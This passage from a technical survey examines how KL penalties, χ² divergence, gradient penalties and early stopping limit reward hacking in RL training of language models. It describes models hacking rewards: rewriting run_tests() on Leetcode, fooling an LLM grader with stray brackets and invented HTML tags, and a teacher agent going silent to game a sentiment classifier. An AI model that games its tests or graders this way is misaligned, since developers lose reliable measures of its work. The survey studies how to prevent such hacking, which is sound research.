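The result depended on how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer. When each prompt accepted a different one, reinforcement learning without a penalty lowered the share of errors from 12.8% to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4%. The reward did not favour correct answers over accepted errors, and the improvement came from the other prompts. If "37" is accepted on one prompt and wrong on the other 63, training lowers its probability on those 63. Because all the prompts share the same weights, the probability of "37" also falls on the prompt that accepts it. When Li and colleagues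 gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, the number of prompts sharing an error no longer mattered.

They then tried six values of β for the KL penalty. When each prompt had a different accepted error, raising β to 0.3 returned the share of errors to its starting level and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 (averages over ten runs). Hacking was already declining without the penalty, so adding it only kept training from removing existing errors.

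The formula for π\* predicts this result closely. It gives an accuracy of about 0.82 at β = 0.3 when applied to the mixture that the model learned before reinforcement learning. It also predicts that about 11% of responses would be wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and 7% would be answers that it rejects. So the penalty preserved old mistakes and slowed learning on the hard prompts.

A penalty should do better when training makes the mix of accepted responses worse. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 prompts, no prompt trained the policy against it, and under GRPO the share of errors rose 66 percentage points above its starting level. Whether the share rises or falls in this environment also depends on the learning rate, though. Li and colleagues didn't report a KL sweep under GRPO, but a strong enough penalty would have to pull the share of errors back towards its original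 12.8%. They think a penalty helps only when the base model's mix is better than the one training would reach.

The Leetcode loophole probably belongs with this second case, since a rigged run_tests() works on every problem. But the comparison is a guess, because a shared error in the multiplication environment is always the same two-digit string, and the researchers planted the errors themselves. They also haven't tested their explanation on a full-sized language model.

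### Matching the budget to the preference data

With a learned reward model, the safe amount of divergence depends on how good the model is, and that depends on its training data. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

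$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)}.$$

Their model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a budget of K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K random draws, which gains at most σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and nothing is known about the others. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the data can support a gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), and the lower of the two limits applies.

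So the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A hundredfold increase in comparisons supports about ln 100 = 4.6 more nats. Adding fewer would leave possible gains unused, and adding more would risk overoptimization. Raising pM from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the achievable gain by only about 29%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The square root of ln M explained 95% to 99% of the variation across settings. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. But ln M fitted nearly as well as its square root, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the preference labels were noisy.

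Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies in these experiments. They used best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled responses by the exponential formula. Best-of-8,192 is only about 8 nats from the reference policy, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The figure of 4.6 nats may therefore be too small for a trained policy. A developer can use the rule to adjust a budget that already works, but not to choose the first budget, because p is unknown. The rule also doesn't apply to RLVR with a fixed program as verifier, because there are no comparisons to collect.

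### The estimator changes the penalty

All of this assumes that the training code applies the penalty as written. Often it doesn't. The code estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and there are several ways to do it. For a token with probability π under the policy and π_ref under the reference policy, let δ = π_ref/π. The common estimators are

$$k_1=-\ln\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln\delta)^2,\qquad k_3=\delta-1-\ln\delta.$$

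Averaged over samples, k₁ and k₃ both equal the true KL divergence, and k₃ usually varies less from sample to sample. But training needs the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Whether it does depends largely on where the code uses the estimate. PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward as a plain number, while GRPO implementations usually add it to the loss and differentiate it.

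*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1:

| Estimator and place | Pull towards the reference policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward | ln(π/π_ref), the correct one | Stable, with better scores than k₃ in the loss |
| k₁ in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| k₃ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
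| k₃ in the loss (GRPO) | 1 − π_ref/π | Stable, with lower scores |

The penalty in the second row does not restrain the policy. Its gradient averages to zero, so it only adds noise. In the third row, k₃ is large for a token that has become much rarer, so subtracting it from the reward makes that token rarer still.

With β at 0.05, the Qwen model trained with k₁ in the reward scored a relative 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain than the one trained with k₃ in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Raising β lowered the scores of both models. These experiments treated the verifier as exact, so they measure how much a penalty lowers scores but not whether it reduces reward hacking.

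GRPO usually puts k₃ in the loss, and this is the worrying form of the KL penalty for reward hacking. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it only approximates the correct pull, and does so poorly when a token has become much more probable. Suppose a single token decides whether the model hacks, and its probability has risen from 0.09% to 79%. The correct pull is ln 878, or about 6.8, but the pull from k₃ in the loss is 0.999 and can never exceed 1.

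Over many samples, k₃ in the loss acts like a KL divergence with the reference policy first. This penalizes the policy heavily for abandoning old responses and very little for adopting new ones. On the first prompt of the earlier example, if one token decides the outcome, the optimum p then satisfies

$$1+\frac{\beta a}{p}=\frac{\beta(1-a)}{1-p},$$

where a is again 0.09%. At β = 0.5 the hack ends at 50% instead of 0.7%, and at β = 0.2 it ends at 80% instead of 12%. A developer who picked β from the standard formula and then ran GRPO with its usual penalty would get far less protection than expected.

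GRPO weakens the penalty further by scaling rewards. It divides each reward by the group's standard deviation but doesn't rescale a penalty in the loss. When one response in 16 succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.24, so β has only about a quarter of its nominal weight relative to the reward. The penalty is therefore weakest when success is rare, as it is when a new hack first appears.

One fix is to use k₂ in the loss, which Liu and colleagues prove has the same gradient as k₁ in the reward, provided that the samples come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k₃ with the gradient of k₂. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open Chinese model, removes the bias by multiplying k₃ by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. Without this correction, k₃ can also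 pull too strongly, because its pull has no upper limit for tokens that have become very rare. The DeepSeek team found that the resulting noise could build up and destabilize training. Its version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation either.

### Changing β during training

A fixed β doesn't fix the divergence. Two runs with the same β can end at different distances from the reference policy, depending on how much reward there is to gain. According to Lambert, the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models avoided this by choosing a target divergence and letting β adjust:

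$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta_{\text{old}}\,(1+0.1\,e),\qquad e=\mathrm{clip}\big(D/D_{\text{target}}-1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\big).$$

Here D is the current KL divergence. β grows when D is above the target and shrinks when D is below it. Runs with different seeds then end up at similar divergences, which makes them easier to compare. The developer is in effect setting a soft limit on the divergence, which the policy can exceed for a while.

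The controller changes β slowly, by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. In the Leetcode experiment, hacking took hold after 80 to 100 steps. If β started at 0.001 and grew at the maximum rate for 100 steps, it would reach only about 0.007. A controller also responds only to the total divergence, regardless of which behaviors cause it. With a target of 10 nats, a policy could learn the 5-nat hack and still be 5 nats below the target.

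Other schedules lower β during training. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Without any penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stopped improving early. With the schedule, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept rising. The schedule was meant to keep the model exploring, and the penalty no longer protects against reward hacking once β reaches zero.

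Another option is a reference reset, where the developer replaces the reference policy with the current one and continues training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared resets with gradually lowering β. Lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, and resets worked better still. The paper attributes this to the penalty keeping the policy in each round close to the region where the previous round had found the reward model to be reliable.

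If the verifier has a permanent loophole, resets could undo the limit. Each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again, so i rounds at one β have the same optimum as a single round at β/i. On the prompt with no correct answers and β = 0.5, the hack would reach 0.7%, 5%, 27% and 73% after rounds one to four. The measured divergence would restart from zero each round, so a plot of it might look normal. A developer who uses resets should therefore also measure the divergence from the original model.

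### Current practice in RLVR

Current values of β are small. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value in RLVR and treats β = 1 as a stress test. Lambert gives 0.05 for open-instruct, a public training library that applies the penalty in the loss. With a reward of 1 for acceptance, a β of 0.04 or 0.05 would let a hack that starts at 0.09% come to dominate the model's answers to any prompt where it finds no correct one. A penalty of this size might still slow the hack, and Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

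Many recipes have dropped the penalty, for several reasons. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another open Chinese model, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics, left it out because the policy and the reference policy together didn't fit in the memory of two GPUs. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) set β to zero because earlier work had found that a penalty can do harm when the reward is exact.

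The last reason depends on the verifier. When a program compares a number with a known answer, there may be little to exploit, so a penalty mostly lowers accuracy. Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, and that the penalty therefore matters less. But a test suite that the model can overwrite is also a verifier, and one failed badly in the Leetcode experiment. The case for dropping the penalty is stronger for mathematics with checked answers than for programming agents that can edit files.

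*DeepSeek-V3.2* takes roughly this approach, keeping a KL penalty but varying its strength by domain. It reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. The same training run uses a language model to grade general tasks, where the scorer is presumably easier to exploit.

Other projects have used a penalty mainly to keep training from collapsing. Lambert, who worked on *Tmax* (2026), an open recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, says that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, a β of 0.005 stabilized training when the responses came from older versions of the policy. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards without a penalty, although that penalty measured change from the policy that generated the batch, not from a fixed reference policy.

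A small penalty isn't always enough even to keep training stable. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles with β = 0.001, and its reward fell to zero around step 900. The paper's explanation is that the penalty limits the average deviation but doesn't stop single samples from causing extreme updates. It tested no other value in that setting. This kind of collapse differs from reward hacking, in which the proxy reward stays high, so a penalty that keeps the reward curve smooth may still do nothing to reduce hacking.

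Researchers have shifted their attention to the gap between the policy being trained and the slightly older one that generates the responses. Lambert attributes this to the spread of agents that take 20 or more turns per task, because small mismatches between the two policies accumulate over those turns. GLM-5's training ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two. Moonshot AI's Kimi models are trained in a similar way, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that Kimi K1.5 and K2 measure change from a policy that is regularly updated during training. Like PPO's clipping, these methods limit each step but not the total distance from the original model.

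## When a KL limit fails, and other measures of distance

Coding mistakes other than a poor choice of estimator can also weaken a KL penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) points out that common gradient estimates ignore how early tokens affect later ones. Better code would fix this, but a KL limit can fail even when the code is correct. The proxy reward may contain enormous errors, KL divergence may increase too little when rare behaviour becomes common, or the reference policy may be a poor standard of good behaviour.

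### Rare responses with enormous scores

A KL limit works only if a small change in the policy can't gain much proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this isn't the case when the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed. Some policies then get arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy, but almost no gain in true reward.

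A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every s > 0,

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty.$$

The normal distribution is light-tailed, while financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

The proof uses a simple construction. Pick a high threshold t and make responses that score above t more likely, without changing the relative probabilities within the group above t or within the group below it. Suppose that the reference policy's responses score above t with probability 1/t³. The ones above t then score 1.5t on average, which gives these results:

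| Threshold t | Probability of a score above t, before | After | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.1% | 150 | 0.027 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.01% | 1,500 | 0.004 |

In each row, the policy gains ten times as much reward as in the row before, with less KL divergence. Raising an event's probability from a to a much larger q adds about q ln(q/a) nats of KL divergence. The gain in reward is proportional to qt, but the logarithm grows far more slowly than t. If the probability of a score above t fell like e⁻ᵗ instead, the logarithm would grow about as fast as t, and a tiny KL divergence would allow only a tiny gain. In the last row, 99.99% of responses come from the same distribution as before, so the average true reward barely changes, provided that the true reward is light-tailed.

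In theory, no β prevents this, because some policy always gains more reward than it loses to the penalty. But training would still have to find such a policy. In the last row, the reference policy produces a suitable response once in 10²¹ attempts, so in practice ordinary sampling would never find one. Kwa and colleagues also say that the outcome depends on how training unfolds.

The two reward models the researchers measured, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, looked light-tailed. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme Starling scores. The highest score they found was 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses.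 But that sequence was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They didn't search all possible sequences, so more extreme scores may exist.

If these models are typical, heavy tails don't explain why gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit. They think the experiments differ from this result because real errors depend on the true reward. In their example, the proxy is very noisy for mediocre responses and exact for all others. Mediocre responses then get nearly all the highest proxy scores, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

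The simplest remedy for heavy tails is a bounded reward. A verifier that gives 0 or 1 has no tail, so this failure can't occur in the usual form of RLVR. Clipping an unbounded reward also works, but it can introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, where clipping the reward would remove its incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. A bounded reward also doesn't stop ordinary hacks, which occurred in the Leetcode experiment even though no response could score more than 3.5.

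### Charging more for rare behaviour

Raising a hack from 0.09% to 79% costs 5 nats, and raising a correct answer from 20% to 79% costs 0.8. So KL divergence charges only about six times as much for the hack, even though the reference policy almost never produced it. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is much stricter:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right].$$

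The χ² divergence is about 692 for the hack, more than 300 times the 2.2 for the correct answer. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself, so a few responses that have become thousands of times more likely can dominate the χ² value.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to prefer χ². It assumes that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward for ordinary behaviour, so it defines a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as occurring when optimizing such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy had. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because a model that hacks some tasks but solves more of the others might not count.

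One example is a traffic simulator where the policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed, and the true reward is based on total commuting time, which is correlated with average speed in normal traffic. But a policy trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

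Let G be the gain in true reward over the reference policy and Ĝ the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\hat G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. With χ² = 692, the proxy gain would have to exceed 15.8 standard deviations to guarantee any true gain. If a verifier gives 0 or 1 and accepts 20% of the reference policy's responses, the largest possible proxy gain is 2 standard deviations. A developer could estimate r by having careful raters score a sample of the reference policy's responses, then use the bound to calculate how far the policy could move before a true gain was no longer guaranteed.

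*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for offline alignment, which means training on a fixed set of preference pairs with no new feedback. Its penalty adds half of the χ² divergence, as defined above, to the KL divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the factor is at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is limited to roughly 11 under the combined penalty and 22,000 under the KL penalty.

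The combined penalty can be compared with plain KL on the two prompts from the previous section. The hack starts at 0.09% on both, and only on the second does the policy also start with some correct answers (20%). The optimal policies are:

| Penalty | First prompt: hack | Second prompt: hack | Second prompt: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 95% | 0.45% | over 99% |
| KL, β = 0.414 | 1% | 0.33% | 73% |
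| KL plus half of χ², β = 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.44% | 97% |

The combined penalty limits the hack while holding back the correct answer much less. But like plain KL, it holds back rare skills as much as rare hacks, so χ² is better suited to making existing abilities more reliable than to teaching new ones.

Huang and colleagues give an example where no β works well for plain KL. A safe response starts with a probability of 50% and has a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses are worth 1 and 0, but the preference data don't show which is which, and all other responses are worth 0. If each rare response starts with a probability of 0.05% and the reward model scores the worthless one highest, plain KL with β = 0.05 gives that response a probability of 96%. Even the best β, about 0.145, gives the safe response only 94%. The combined penalty at β = 0.05 gives it 99.4%.

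Their algorithm changes one line of direct preference optimization, a popular offline method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Given enough data, the trained policy is guaranteed to be nearly as good as any policy whose responses the preference data cover well. Methods based on plain KL generally need data that cover every policy the training could produce. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that rewards are bounded and that the model can represent the optimal policy. The best β also depends on quantities the developer doesn't know.

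### Measuring where the policy ends up

In a task with many steps, small changes to each action can add up. In one environment, Laidlaw and colleagues simulate patients with type 1 diabetes, using a proxy reward that overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range.

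Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails, in general, to guarantee an improvement in true reward. They instead measure the divergence between the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. Occupancy measures are harder to compare than action probabilities, so the team trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimates the divergence from its output.

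They tested the penalties in five environments, with five random seeds per setting. The table shows each method's median true reward at its best penalty weight. Higher is better, so −1.15 beats −1.25.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
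| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | – | – |

Without a penalty, the policy ended up worse than the reference policy every time. In the glucose environment, switching from actions to occupancy made a large difference, and switching from KL to χ² made a small one. Switching to χ² made a large difference only in the gridworld. When Laidlaw and colleagues counted only the states visited, not the actions, KL did better than χ² in the pandemic environment (−10.24 against −10.68).

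For a chatbot that writes one response, the occupancy measure is the same as the distribution of responses. In this setting, χ² reached 16.94 and KL reached 16.81. The KL result varied by 0.27 between seeds, so this isn't strong evidence that χ² gives a better chatbot, though χ² was more consistent. Occupancy may matter more for agents that use tools over many turns, because their actions affect what they see next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this but did not test it on a language-model agent.

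### Staying where the reward model is accurate

KL and χ² both measure distance from the reference policy. But a learned reward model's reliability depends on whether a response resembles the data the model was trained on, and a response far from the reference policy can still be well covered by that data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to measure this coverage directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*.

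The reward model learns both to score responses and to predict the next token in the responses from its own preference data. If the predicted probability of a token is zero, the token is unsupported, meaning that the data gives no basis for judging a response that contains it. A language model never predicts exactly zero, so in practice this requires a cutoff. During reinforcement learning, the value model learns to assign unsupported tokens the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their normal value, however far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

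To test this idea, Dai and colleagues compared responses generated during training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. When all tokens were supported, the proxy and the gold judge preferred the same response in 75.91% of pairs. When some were unsupported, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The gold judge was based on Llama 3 8B, the policy was Alpaca-7B, and the proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With the new method, gold reward rose throughout training for all three proxies. Most of the alternatives, including a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, still led to overoptimization, and unsupported tokens became much more common as overoptimization set in. Dai and colleagues also tried several weights for the KL penalty, and gold reward began to fall at smaller KL divergences with the penalty,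 while their method still worked at larger ones. By the frontier test, this is better evidence than a lower final KL divergence would be.

The method doesn't help when the reward model is wrong about responses similar to its training data. If raters consistently preferred long answers, those answers are well represented in the data, and the policy can still exploit the preference. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a fixed program like run_tests(), which has no training data.

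*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar responses. Training with this model did not need a KL penalty, although the penalty helped a great deal with the original reward model.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

A developer might choose a reference policy because it imitates people who would never do some harmful thing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that keeping a policy close to the reference doesn't keep it close to the people the reference imitates.

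Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. The imitator is still an excellent model of people, since the KL divergence from people to imitator is only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes does what they never do. A reinforcement learning agent can go further and make the action common. Qwen3-4B started with a small probability of this kind, a hack rate of 0.09%.

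A good imitator has reason to leave such probabilities above zero, because its data doesn't settle what people would do in a situation unlike any it contains. The imitator has to spread its probability over many possible behaviours. Cohen and colleagues formalize this with an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives simpler ones more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit an explanation takes to write down.

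Any explanation of how people behave can be extended with the exception "after event E, switch to the behaviour that earns the most reward". If E has never happened, both versions fit the data equally well. If the exception takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator gives the extended version at least about a millionth of the original's weight. A policy that switches to reward-seeking after E therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it keeps seeking reward.

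More training data barely helps. It rules out exceptions based on events that have already occurred, but simple new events keep coming up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. So the safe KL budget also grows extremely slowly.

The theorem shows that a policy of this kind exists with a small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy is dangerous only if getting close to the maximum reward requires bad behaviour and the agent is capable enough to find that behaviour. Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's lines. Mixtral was also the reference policy.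 The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were.

The researchers couldn't find a KL penalty weight that worked. Either the agent found a strategy with such a high reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never started learning. They switched to a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, built into the network.

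With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns. Once the conversation had become silent, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher fell silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat one in 84.7%.

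A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if its initial probability is one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent while a student asks for help. When they made the conversations longer but kept the total budget at 20 nats, an even larger share of the teacher's turns were empty, although the KL divergence per token was lower. A developer should therefore set the budget for the whole conversation rather than per token.

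The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple, unusual pattern with little KL divergence. It doesn't confirm the theorem's assumption that high-reward behaviour is simple in general, because silence is simple whatever the reward.

One proposed remedy is a more cautious reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people being imitated and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one model gives an action 2% and another gives it zero, the reference probability is zero. As long as the true model is in the set, a policy within a given KL limit of this reference is also within that limit of the people's actual behavior. The reference probabilities can add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to compute this reference policy for a language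 model, so the remedy remains theoretical.

### Limiting changes on the prompt

The limits so far apply to the responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, instead limits changes in how the model processes the prompt. A language model also predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, though nobody uses these predictions. Reinforcement learning changes them as a side effect, because the same weights process prompt and response. The method, prompt KL regularization, penalizes the KL divergence of these predictions from the reference model's and does not constrain the response.

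In three tasks, it kept hack rates below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Accuracy on the real task stayed the same or improved. Two further experiments suggest why. In one, adding a fixed vector to the model's activations reduced hacking, and it lowered accuracy less when added on the prompt than on the response. In the other, swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking from one to another, or reduce it. A model that learns to hack may therefore first learn to interpret the task differently, for instance as a request to pass the tests by any means.

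These effects are large, but they are mainly relative to standard training, not to an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. The method also has no guarantee like the ones for response KL, because the response distribution can in principle change completely while the prompt predictions stay the same. A developer who uses it still needs to measure hacking directly.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* restricts weight updates to directions found in training runs without hacking. This requires the developer to have such runs.

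### Preferring flat optima

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, besides comparing reference resets, proposes replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on steepness. If J is the average proxy reward, training maximizes

$$J-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2,$$

where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours flat optima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward. The policy can move as far from the reference policy as it likes.

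The argument is that a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error, because two answers that mean nearly the same thing should have similar true rewards. If the proxy scores them very differently, at least one score must be wrong. The paper proves a version of this for actions that vary continuously, assuming the true reward is smooth. Text is not continuous, and in mathematics changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the case for language models depends mostly on experiments.

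The experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The AlpacaFarm figure is how often a judge preferred the model's response to a reference response on a set of general instructions. The GSM8K figure is accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems. For GSM8K, either a program or a language model provided the reward during training.

| Task | Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
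|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

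The last two rows are the clearest test of reward hacking. The judge was given the correct answer, but the policy still learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. For the larger model, unpenalized training reduced accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. An ordinary KL penalty prevented most of that loss, and the gradient penalty prevented more. When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points, while the gradient penalty raised it by about four.

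The method must calculate the gradient a second time, at slightly shifted weights. In one set of runs, this increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

Some hacks may be flat, however, and the paper warns that its method could then encourage reward hacking. The Leetcode loophole may be one of them, because almost any run_tests() that raises no error earns full marks, so a policy could vary its hack in many ways without losing reward. None of the paper's experiments included a loophole like that.

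## Stopping early and taking small steps

The limits discussed so far change the training objective. A developer can instead keep the original objective and either stop training sooner or make each update smaller. Early stopping needs no penalty term or β, but the developer has to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping.

### A procedure for early stopping

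Early stopping needs a second measure of quality that training never uses, such as a stronger judge, a hidden set of tests or people's ratings. The procedure is then:

1. Before training, choose the second measure and set aside a few hundred prompts.
2. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals, for instance every 25 steps.
3. Generate responses to the same prompts from each checkpoint and score them with the second measure.
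4. Stop when the score hasn't improved for several checkpoints in a row. Keep the checkpoint with the best score, not the last one.
5. Score the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

Step 4 includes waiting because the scores are noisy. If a model solves 35% of problems, its score on 300 problems has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. With new problems each time, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a real fall from 35% to 30% could easily go unnoticed. Using the same problems for every checkpoint removes some of this noise. Step 5 corrects for a different error. If 18 checkpoints are equally good and each gets its own 300 problems, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average.

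Stopping late loses little true reward if the reward's peak is flat. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, a policy at twice the ideal KL divergence still keeps 92% of the best possible gain. A hack like the one in the Leetcode runs can take over much faster, so the developer needs the saved checkpoints.

### Why the training reward can't show when to stop

Developers typically judge a model during training by its average reward, according to *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). That paper proposes looking at the rewards of individual samples instead, especially harder ones, over a window of recent steps. This should give a steadier score, but the score still comes from the proxy reward, so a hack that earns full marks on problems the model can't solve would make a checkpoint look better.

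Overoptimization doesn't show up in the training reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained with only a reward model, its score kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined.

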